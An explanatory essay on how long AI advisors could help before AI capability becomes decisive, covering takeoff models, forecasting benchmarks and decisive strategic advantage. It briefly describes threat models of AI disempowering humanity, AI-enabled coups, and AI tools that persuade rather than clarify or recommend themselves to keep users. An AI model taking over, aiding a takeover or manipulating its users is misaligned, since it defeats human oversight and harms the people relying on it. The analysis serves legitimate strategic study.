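# How long AI advisors could help before AI capability becomes decisive, under fast and gradual takeoff

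## The question and the quantities in it

AI advisors are AI systems that people use to forecast events, analyse options or recommend decisions, while people still make the decisions. Some researchers hope that these advisors will help governments and AI companies cope with much more powerful AI. For that to happen, the advice has to become good before some AI system, or whoever controls it, grows strong enough to dominate everyone else, with enough time in between for people to use it. Andreas Stuhlmüller, in an October 2025 talk at The Curve, a conference on AI, put the question as whether AI will make us wise enough fast enough.

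Stuhlmüller co-founded and runs Elicit, whose software helps people find and interpret scientific literature. In the written version of the talk, Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, he describes a scenario he thinks many people have in mind. AI reaches roughly human level, companies set it to work on AI research, and progress speeds up. People can then get vastly more work done, but they have only "maybe 6-12 months?" until superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. He offers no calculation for that number. He also thinks people could build many of the tools he wants, such as systems that lay out conditional forecasts, with AI that already exists. If he is right, the useful period starts well before those 6 to 12 months.

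The worry that human power grows faster than understanding is much older than AI. Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, responded to an optimistic forecast by J. B. S. Haldane with the fear that dominant groups would use science to increase their own power. In a later essay, *Knowledge and Wisdom*, Russell concluded that every increase in skill makes wisdom more necessary, because skill makes people better at achieving their purposes, including unwise ones. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, applied the thought to human extinction. He argues that humanity has been able to destroy itself since the atomic bomb, while its wisdom "lags dangerously behind". Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon turned the worry into a strategy for AI, which is to put the intellectual progress that reduces risk ahead of the progress that increases it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual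 Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* takes up this strategy. Stuhlmüller's version of the worry differs from Russell's because the technology that adds to human power might also add to human judgment.

### The window and its two parts

The window opens when AI advice first becomes good enough to improve important decisions (the opening threshold) and closes when AI capability becomes decisive (the closing threshold). Capability is decisive when some AI system or its controller could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete domination.

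*window = closing date − opening date*

The window could be negative, meaning that AI capability becomes decisive before AI advisors can give good advice. The advice would then come too late to affect who gets the advantage or how.

The unit is calendar time, because AI advisors may think very fast but parliaments, courts and company boards do not. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the past century's technological progress compressed into ten years. On that schedule, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to settle his response to Khrushchev's ultimatum. They expect AI advisors to help, perhaps a lot, but expect slow human thinking and institutional timetables to keep delaying decisions.

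Full research automation, the point at which AI can do all the work of an AI company's human researchers, divides the window in two:

*window = (automation date − opening date) + (closing date − automation date)*

Forecasters already divide the problem at roughly the same point. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates AI progress in three stages. The first ends with an automated coder that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. The second ends with an AI that matches the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, which makes human researchers obsolete. The third ends with superintelligence. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, presents a smaller model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and stops at the automation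 of research. METR treats the time from there to superintelligence as a separate question, takeoff, which its model does not predict.

The 6 to 12 months in Stuhlmüller's talk all come after automation. They are an estimate of the whole window only if advice becomes good just when automation arrives and the window closes with superintelligence.

Some invented dates show how much the timing of good advice matters. Suppose full research automation arrives at the start of 2031, and capability becomes decisive either six months later (a fast takeoff) or three years later (a slower one). If good advice also arrives at the start of 2031, the window for it to help is six months or three years, depending only on takeoff speed. If good advice arrives at the start of 2027, the window is four and a half or seven years. Takeoff speed still makes a difference of two and a half years, but delaying automation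 from 2031 to 2034 would add three. If good advice came only with automation, the same delay would add nothing, because the window would both start and end three years later.

The lower the opening threshold, the more the window depends on when automation arrives, and the less, proportionally, on what happens afterwards. That arrival date is very uncertain. METR found that changing a single parameter in the AI Futures Model could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter governs whether the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, and METR suspects that nobody can estimate it precisely. The AI Futures Project has since added two other methods of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on company revenue. All three methods give similar dates. A separate check,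 which compares actual progress with the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, suggests a date between mid-2027 and early 2028. The agreement is encouraging, but the forecasters chose the parameters for all three methods themselves and still describe themselves as very uncertain.

### Takeoff and what drives it

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it, and its speed is measured by how long that takes. Most attempts to estimate the speed rely on effective compute. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defines this as physical computing power multiplied by the quality of the software that uses it. If one arithmetic operation spent on training with 2025 software achieves as much as ten did with 2020 software, effective compute has grown tenfold on the same chips.

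Both factors have been growing quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse collect estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year and the efficiency of training algorithms about threefold a year, for a combined growth of more than tenfold a year. Davidson (2024), in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, uses "software" to mean every source of progress other than compute, including better algorithms, data, prompting and tooling, and guesses that it accounted for about half of AI progress over five years.

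In a software-driven takeoff, the software factor accelerates on its own. AI systems improve algorithms, data and training methods, the improved systems do better research, and capability climbs steeply on the chips that companies already own. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how this loop could fizzle out. The first generation of AI researchers might double the performance of the next, that generation might manage only a 1.5-fold improvement, and the gains would die away. For progress to stay fast, each doubling of research effort has to at least double software performance, many times over. They put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

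The alternative is hardware-limited progress, where the supply of chips, power and computing time for experiments sets the pace. More and cleverer researchers help less if they have to compete for the same machines. A software-driven takeoff mainly shortens the time after automation. Hardware limits can lengthen the window both before and after automation, since a chip shortage that slows takeoff may well have delayed automation too.

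One weakness of effective compute is that it depends on a separate measure of capability. New software counts as ten times better than the old if it reaches the same capability with a tenth of the computing power, so one needs a way to tell when capabilities are equal. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this, and adds that treating training compute as one number that determines capability looks increasingly doubtful. This matters for the window in which AI advisors could help, because a measure based largely on coding may track progress toward automation well and still poorly predict when AI will give good advice on a treaty.

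### Measures of takeoff speed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classified takeoffs by length. According to AI Impacts' summary, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Usage has since changed. A takeoff of six to twelve months would be moderate by Bostrom's definition, but one forecaster at the AI Futures Project counts anything under a year from automated coder to superintelligence as fast.

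In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed a different test, based on economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now, so even a slow takeoff by this definition would be the fastest economic change in history. In a slow takeoff, the world would spend some years with AI that is already transforming it before the most extreme changes arrive. Capable advisors would be most useful during those years.

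Economic output can also be a misleading measure of takeoff speed. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. If the AI part starts tiny and grows quickly, total output barely moves until AI is close to transformative, then rises sharply. Takeoff then counts as fast even though the technology has advanced gradually. In such a world, good advice could circulate for years without visibly affecting output, and someone could gain a decisive military or political advantage before output rises. The dates at which AI reaches given capabilities define the window for useful advice, though they are harder to measure than output.

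Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy uses a third measure, the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His median estimate is about three years. In the same report, he guesses that the step Bostrom had in mind, from human-level AI to superintelligence, takes less than a year. The two estimates don't conflict, even if both are quoted as "takeoff", because they cover different periods.

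### Why forecast dates cannot simply be subtracted

The date when AI advisors become useful and the date when AI capability becomes decisive tend to move together, so we can't estimate the window between them by subtracting the median forecast for the first from the median forecast for the second.

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, the window opens in 2027 and closes in 2028. In the other, it opens in 2031 and closes in 2036. The window lasts one year in the first world and five in the second, so a plan that needs three years fails in half the cases. Using the average opening and closing dates, 2029 and 2032, gives a three-year window, which occurs in neither world. Treating the dates as unrelated is worse, because an opening in 2031 could then be paired with a closing in 2028, for a window of minus three years, and an opening in 2027 with a closing in 2036, for a window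 of nine.

Subtracting the average opening date from the average closing date gives the average window, but doing the same with medians may not give the median window. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, in which the window runs from 2027 to 2028, from 2029 to 2036, and from 2031 to 2033. The median opening date is 2029 and the median closing date is 2033, four years apart. But the windows last one, seven and two years, so the median window is two years.

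The dates are probably linked. Davidson points out that if human-level AI is easy to build, the remaining distance from today's systems is short, so takeoff, which covers part of that distance, must be short too. Developers would also still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff began, and could speed up by using more. The AI Futures Project's simulations show a similar pattern. In 17% of all runs, improvements in research judgment alone make each doubling of research speed take less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder) in 2027, the share is 35%. Early automation therefore tends to come with fast takeoff, so both parts of the window shrink together.

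Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind that model, is not sure the correlation is real. He suspects that if automation comes late, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then, and the first methods to achieve automation will probably waste a lot of it. That would leave plenty of room for rapid improvement, and takeoff could be extremely fast. On that view, very little time would remain after late automation, so even the direction of the correlation is open to dispute.

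Subtracting dates from different forecasters is even less reliable. METR's small model puts 99% automation of AI research at about 2032, and the AI Futures Project's comparison with its earlier scenario puts the automated coder in 2027 or early 2028. The resulting gap of four or five years means almost nothing, because the models rest on different assumptions and on evidence from different months. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it, so they should not be combined with a date that allows for such delays. Both dates have to come from the same run of one model, or from one forecaster's account of a single course of events, and the gap between them has to be calculated before any averaging.

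## When AI advice becomes good enough to improve judgment

Whether an AI advisor is good enough depends on what people ask it. A model that gives sound odds on next month's interest rate decision may still be useless on a treaty meant to last fifty years. The window could therefore open at any of three thresholds:

- Threshold A: AI matches expert forecasters on questions that reality soon settles.
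- Threshold B: AI makes society's capacity for strategic research, meaning work on what is coming and what to do about it, a hundred times larger.
- Threshold C: AI gives reliable advice on questions that nobody can check quickly, such as long-range strategy or ethics.

### Matching the best human forecasters

Researchers know most about threshold A, because short-range forecasts prove right or wrong within weeks or months. The human benchmark is superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for a small group of people whose forecasts are unusually accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, runs ForecastBench, a public test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are generated automatically from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, the market questions, come from prediction markets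 and forecasting sites. They are more often about one-off events, such as whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire.

The institute grades forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Exaggerating doesn't pay. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, then

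*expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²*

An honest and well-informed forecaster can bring the second term to zero, but nobody can reduce the first, which reflects the uncertainty in the event itself. A perfect forecaster would still average 0.25 on coin tosses and under 0.05 on events with a 95% chance of happening.

Raw Brier scores are misleading when two forecasters have answered different questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains. ForecastBench's superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the latest AI systems have answered none of them. So the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score. For market questions in the main contest, that estimate is the market's own Brier score on the day forecasts were due. A forecaster who scores 0.08 where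 the market scored 0.10 gets −0.02. For the data questions, the institute infers difficulty from how other forecasters did.

*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) found that when the benchmark began, expert forecasters beat the best model by a margin unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported that the human lead was 0.017 Brier points by early 2026, or about one year of AI progress. Extending the trend, they expected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

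AI systems seem to have reached parity with superforecasters a little early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the answers of several models. On market questions, it was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters.

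A system can be statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters and still be less accurate. If Cassi's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would still occur 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is about 15%, which makes a real human lead more plausible.

By October, the institute's accuracy index stood at 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always said 50% would score 50, so both were well above guessing but far from perfect. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that someone who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events, all of which then happened, would score 68.9.

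### Objections to the parity result

Within weeks, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, published a rebuttal titled *Not So Fast*. The company objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with a single snapshot of people from 2024. Those people also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally argue with each other and revise. The company also thinks many of the market questions are too easy to look up, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

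Good Judgment's other complaint is that the AI systems may have copied market prices. Both the AI systems and the human forecasters could see a recent market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and did as well as the market, while superforecasters did better than both. That test covers little more than a dozen decisions, though, because it starts in November 2024 and the Federal Reserve meets only eight times a year.

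In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, nearly all of them AI systems, did significantly worse than they would have done by submitting the market price they were shown. None demonstrably beat the price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since a few of so many entries will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. When the institute ran its own simpler models without the price, they scored 51.5 on the market questions, barely better than constant fifty-fifty forecasts. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 71 by copying it.

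This matters a lot for advice, because most decisions facing a minister or a company board have no market price to start from. But the simpler models also lacked the search tools that the best systems use, so 51.5 is weak evidence of what the best systems could do on their own.

The same analysis counters part of Good Judgment's case. The superforecasters also had the market prices, and some of their written explanations refer to them, so both sides had that help. Dominus also checked whether the humans' market questions were unusually easy or hard, and found that correcting for the mix hardly changed their score. But no adjustment can substitute for testing superforecasters in 2026 with that year's methods and AI tools. The institute acknowledged in its July announcement that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and promised a new human round for the autumn.

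The forecasting site Metaculus avoids both the old baseline and the difficulty adjustment. It has ten professional forecasters, its Pros, answer the same live questions as the AI bots, and hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It then combines the forecasts of the ten Pros and compares them with the combined forecasts of ten bots, which it picks by their results on other questions. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the record so far:

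| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For the first four seasons, the bots showed no sign of catching up with the Pros. Then the gap almost vanished within a year, and neither of the 2026 differences is statistically significant. Good Judgment's rebuttal quoted Metaculus as saying that its Pros had led in every quarterly competition "by a large margin", but that is no longer true. The best individual forecasters are still human. In summer 2026, four Pros finished ahead of every bot. Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts afterwards, so its contest doesn't show how well they would do by working together. Good Judgment considers such teamwork essential.

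Together, the two contests make mid-2026 a reasonable date for threshold A, at least for specialised systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind those systems. The remaining disputes could move the threshold date by some months, but probably not by years.

### What forecasting skill adds to a decision

Threshold A is stricter than it needs to be in one respect, because advice a little worse than a superforecaster's would still improve many decisions that would otherwise be made without a forecast. Hardly any decisions today get help from superforecasters, who cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked a commercial AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It read 212 sources and gave a 7% probability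 in five minutes, for $8.

Good advice requires much more than accurate forecasts. Someone choosing between two policies needs conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under each. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on these, about a year before Alexander wrote, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters in late 2026.

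Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a recession is likely to make voters throw out the government, and is also likely to continue under the next one. A forecaster would be right to say that the economy will probably be weak if the opposition wins, but the opposition's victory wouldn't be the cause. To isolate the effect of a choice, a forecaster has to hold the other important factors fixed, and even ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations. AI can work through that many, but nobody can rerun history to check the results. The institute is therefore testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

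AI forecasters also do badly at predicting AI progress, where good advice would matter most for the window. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. AI solved one within months. If AI advisors also underestimate AI progress when governments ask how long they have, their advice will encourage governments to wait.

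People need more than a single probability to decide what to do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that decision-makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, expects AI to help because it can answer follow-up questions that would be too slow and expensive to put to a panel of people. Harford is more doubtful. He thinks much of the value of forecasting comes from experts and decision-makers thinking through the possibilities together, which they skip if a machine gives them a number.

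It is also unclear how much better AI forecasts can become than those of the best humans. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because people are already close to the limit set by chance. In the formula above, they think the first term makes up nearly all of the remaining error. If they are right, later gains in this kind of advice will come from making it faster and cheaper and covering more questions.

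### A hundredfold increase in strategic research

Threshold B is the point at which society can do a hundred times as much useful strategic thinking about its situation as it could in 2026. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed it that year to help decide which research questions to leave for later. They guessed that society would reach it in about 5 years (around 2031), with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15 years (2027 to 2041).

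The estimate is a self-described eyeballed guess, offered for concreteness. It isn't based on a model or trend, and it comes with no method for measuring capacity. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so reaching it in 5 years would require capacity to double every nine months. The early end of the range requires a doubling every 2.7 months, and the late end one every 27 months. The range is wide enough to include both a world in which AI soon takes over most research and one in which it remains an assistant for a decade.

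AI has already made some parts of the work much faster. De Neufville says an AI can do in half an hour research and analysis that would take him a week. If a week means 40 working hours, that is 80 times faster. But the parts that AI doesn't speed up soon take up most of the time. Suppose research and analysis take 80% of a project's time, and deciding what to ask and whether to believe the answer takes the other 20%. Making the first part 80 times faster makes the whole project less than five times faster. For the same researchers to complete a hundred times as many projects, the work they still do themselves would have to take less than 1% of the time a project takes now.

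The definition also doesn't specify who has the capacity. If one AI company gained a hundredfold increase and used it for product plans, that would do little for a parliament. A hundred times as many reports would also be much less useful than a hundred times as much understanding, especially if most of the reports were plausible but wrong.

### Questions with no quick check

There is no agreed date for threshold C, mainly because there is no test for it. ForecastBench can show progress because its questions close and forecasts can be checked against the outcomes. On Alexander's question about colds, the first AI system gave 7%, a second gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but forecasters who have read the same evidence can make the same mistake, and the question won't be resolved until 2040.

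Long-range forecasts can at least be checked eventually. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests partly avoiding the delay by training models only on material from before a certain date, then asking them about events that have happened since. For example, researchers could ask a model trained only on material up to 1990 to make a twenty-year forecast, and check the answer today. This would show whether a method works over long periods, but not whether it works in a future unlike anything in the historical record.

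Ethical and conceptual questions don't have even that. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks how anyone could tell whether a clarification really clarifies a question or just feels satisfying. People are poor judges of this in the moment, and a model that learns from their approval may learn to persuade them rather than clarify. This is one reason threshold C may come later than A and B. It also means people could still disagree about whether AI had reached C long after it had, or believe it had reached C too early.

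### From capable models to advice that people use

Each threshold has three dates: when models could give the advice, when someone builds a tool that provides it, and when decision-makers use it. The mid-2026 date for threshold A is the first of these. Tools arrived at the same time, since several companies already sell AI forecasts. If governments took until 2029 to consult these tools on serious questions, a window counted from 2026 would include three years in which good advice was available but did not affect their decisions.

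Forethought describes how the main obstacle changes from one of these stages to the next. Around 2024, the models were too weak. By 2026, they were good enough for many useful tools, but nobody had yet put in the effort to build them. As AI takes over more of the design and programming, effort should matter less and three other things should matter more.

Computing power is one input to building a strong AI advice tool. Someone with a large computing budget could turn it directly into research and development, and have a strong tool soon after models became capable of building it. The most likely candidates are AI companies, governments and very rich donors, who may have other priorities. Another input is some way of telling good answers from bad ones. This is easy to get for forecasting, where answers can be checked against outcomes, and very hard to get for conceptual research. People can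 judge quality instead, but their judgments become relatively more expensive as machines do more of everything else.

The remaining one is trust, which will probably speed up least, because people have to see a tool work well before they rely on it. An earlier Forethought essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), recommends showing AI companies and governments early what AI advice can do, since they will have the best models and make many of the most important decisions. Forecasting tools have an advantage here because they can have public track records.

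People may reject an AI forecaster's advice even when it has a good record. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They put its chances at 1% and 2.2%. He belongs to a movement that is putting much of its money and energy into such a treaty, and he admits that he dismissed the answers, though he worries in the same essay that other people won't trust AI forecasters enough. He argued that the forecasters haven't proved they can answer questions this unusual. Officials who receive unwelcome advice about AI will be able to make the same argument, sometimes correctly.

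People can also trust a tool too early. Forethought worries that a mediocre or biased system could become popular before better ones exist, then keep its users by recommending itself. It also worries that people may adopt AI tools for conceptual research before anyone knows how to judge them. Decision-makers would then rely on AI for questions of strategy and ethics before threshold C, and the advice could make their decisions worse.

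## When AI capability becomes decisive

The window for AI advisors to help closes when a company, a government or an AI system could take over the world, even if it chooses not to. Bostrom calls this position a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as being far enough ahead, in technology and in other ways, to achieve "complete world domination".

It can be hard to tell, even in hindsight, whether anyone has had such an advantage. Readers of Bostrom's book disagreed about one case in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), which summarizes his chapter on the subject. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world just after 1945 by bombing Soviet cities while it alone had atomic weapons. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing most of its manufacturing to the German invasion, so losing a few more cities wouldn't have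 crippled it. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have struggled to do so.

### Three closing thresholds

The window could close at any of three thresholds:

- Threshold 1: AI systems could disempower humanity despite people's countermeasures.
- Threshold 2: One company or state could use AI to dominate its rivals.
- Threshold 3: AI reaches superintelligence.

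Threshold 1 comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who asks when AI systems will be able to disempower humanity, regardless of their goals. Carlsmith says this depends partly on people's defences, such as software too secure for an AI to break into, monitoring that spots AI systems acting on their own, and quick tests and vaccines against engineered diseases. A model that could take over a badly defended world might have no chance in a well-defended one. People can therefore delay threshold 1 without slowing AI down, partly with AI's help. This would extend what Carlsmith calls the sweet spot, in which AI can greatly help with safety but can't yet take over.

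At threshold 2, people still control the AI, but too few of them do. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that who those people are depends on what drives the takeoff. If better software is enough to drive it, whoever owns the most chips and the best algorithms controls the process. Power could end up with one country or even one company, whose leaders might use AI to stage a coup. If progress also needs better chips, the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, gain leverage. If it needs many more factories, mines and power stations, power spreads further, and China and the Gulf states matter more.

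Most models of takeoff use threshold 3 because it is easier to date. A forecaster only has to compare AI with people at cognitive tasks, without guessing who would win a war or a power struggle. But the period in which AI advisors could help ends when someone could win such a struggle, which may happen before or after superintelligence.

AI could be worse than the best humans at most things and still be good enough at hacking, persuasion or weapons design to cross threshold 1 or 2. A state with a large nuclear arsenal might need only an AI that can find its rival's submarines. An AI system also might not have to fight humanity as a whole. In the discussion under Grace's summary, Kokotajlo pointed to the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men defeated empires with the help of local rebels. He suggested that an AI takeover might look like a war between human factions, with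 the AI advising one of them on strategy.

Thresholds 1 and 2 could also come after superintelligence. Grace notes that a very capable AI might run as many copies working for different owners. Together, the copies could far outclass humanity without giving any one owner an advantage over the others. By contrast, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argues in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. But the United States had nuclear weapons to itself for four years and didn't dominate the world, so even an advantage on that scale may not bring dominance unless its holder is willing to use it.

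### What a lead is worth

Suppose one company is six months ahead, meaning its nearest rival's best AI is as good as the leader's was six months ago. If AI starts improving ten times as fast, a six-month lead will equal five years of progress at today's pace.

*gap in capability = length of the lead × pace of progress*

The formula holds only if the leader has kept up the faster pace for the whole lead. If the leader sped up only three months ago, the gap is three months of progress at the old pace plus three months at the new one, which equals two and three-quarter years of progress at the old pace.

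A faster takeoff favours the leader only if the leader keeps the cause of the speed-up to itself for a while. If the leader is using an AI researcher that its rival won't have for another six months, the lead stays six months in calendar time, but the gap grows to five years of progress. If both companies can buy the same AI researcher on the same day, the gap stays at half a year of progress, which the rival can now cover in about 18 days.

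A large gap may not last. If progress falls back to today's pace, six months later the company will again be only half a year of progress ahead. It could cross threshold 2 and then lose its advantage without using it. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom found that leading projects in past technology races were typically a few months to a few years ahead, so a six-month lead in AI would not be unusual.

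How large an AI capability gap must be to be decisive depends on how well rivals can defend themselves. Nuclear weapons are the hardest defense to overcome. Two guests told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that seeking AI-enabled dominance over a nuclear power would be a massive and unlikely gamble. A state can't test a first strike on the real target, so it can rarely be nearly certain of success. A strike that destroyed 95% of a 300-warhead arsenal would leave 15 warheads. The guests thought the most plausible way around this was a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons. Five years of progress might be decisive against a country without nuclear weapons but insufficient against one that has them.

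### Decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff

People often associate decisive advantage with a sudden takeoff, in which an AI quickly becomes too intelligent for humans to control (Sotala 2016, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*). In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, Christiano argued that a small group was unlikely to gain such an advantage. He said that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling them widely than by keeping them, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. This argument is weaker now that AI projects have grown. By the same reasoning, a project that spends $100 billion would need to become only about 100 times more productive.

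In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Ironclad steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the combined world of 1910. If progress is 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as those 30 years, and if it is 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough.

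Kokotajlo offered a simple model of how one project could get far ahead even when all the others together do much more research. In the model, each project can use everything that others publish, plus its own secrets. Suppose the leader makes 12 secret discoveries a year and each of nine rivals makes 10. After three years, the rivals have 270 secrets between them, but each can use only its own 30, while the leader has 36. The leader's advantage keeps growing even though it does only about 12% of the secret research. That advantage grows faster if discoveries help to make further discoveries.

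The model depends on secrecy. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they still depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo also thought investors or governments would support a leading project for about five years without demanding profits.

His numbers leave less margin than he suggested. He imagined the leader's advantage shrinking to six months, which he valued at 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months would be worth 5 to 50 years, and it would be worth 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times faster. His historical cases also involve whole countries, which had armies and the industries to supply them. A company with technology 30 years ahead has neither,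 and even the Germany of 1939 might have run out of fuel in the world of 1910.

Secrecy is also expensive. If AI is making the whole economy grow very fast, rivals that sell their AI can reinvest the proceeds, and the secretive project's backers soon look poor by comparison. But the project could still sell AI services without revealing how they work, as Google does with search. A government could fund a secret project even more easily, by taxing the growing economy. Rivals might also join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo thought such coalitions would be hard to form, and that a successful one would itself be a project with a decisive advantage.

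Within months, Kokotajlo realised that one of his key arguments was seriously flawed. He published a corrected version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, so the 30% shouldn't be quoted as his settled view. Despite the flaw, a gradual takeoff can still produce a decisive advantage if one project, most plausibly one backed by a government, keeps its methods secret while they speed up its work.

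### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might not need to threaten anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size stays the same. But once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, and growth may keep speeding up. Most economists don't expect anything so dramatic. Davidson illustrates the idea with the equation

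*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*

where *Y₀* is an economy's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one group of countries starts with an output of 60 and the rest of the world with 40, and *k* is 0.001 per year. They start out growing at 6% and 4% a year. After 15 years, the first group produces 600 and the rest 100, so its share has risen from 60% to 86%. A year later, it is 93%. Soon after that the equation gives infinite output, so it can describe only part of any real course of events.

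Trade makes this harder for a single country, because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it, so the leader needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought considers that plausible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Breaking off trade would hurt everyone at first, because no country can make advanced chips alone, but a very fast-growing economy would soon recover.

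Davidson finds another objection more convincing: lagging countries can copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to countries with factories and workers, so many of the new robots would be built in places like Germany. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It might then make its lead permanent by claiming energy and materials in space.

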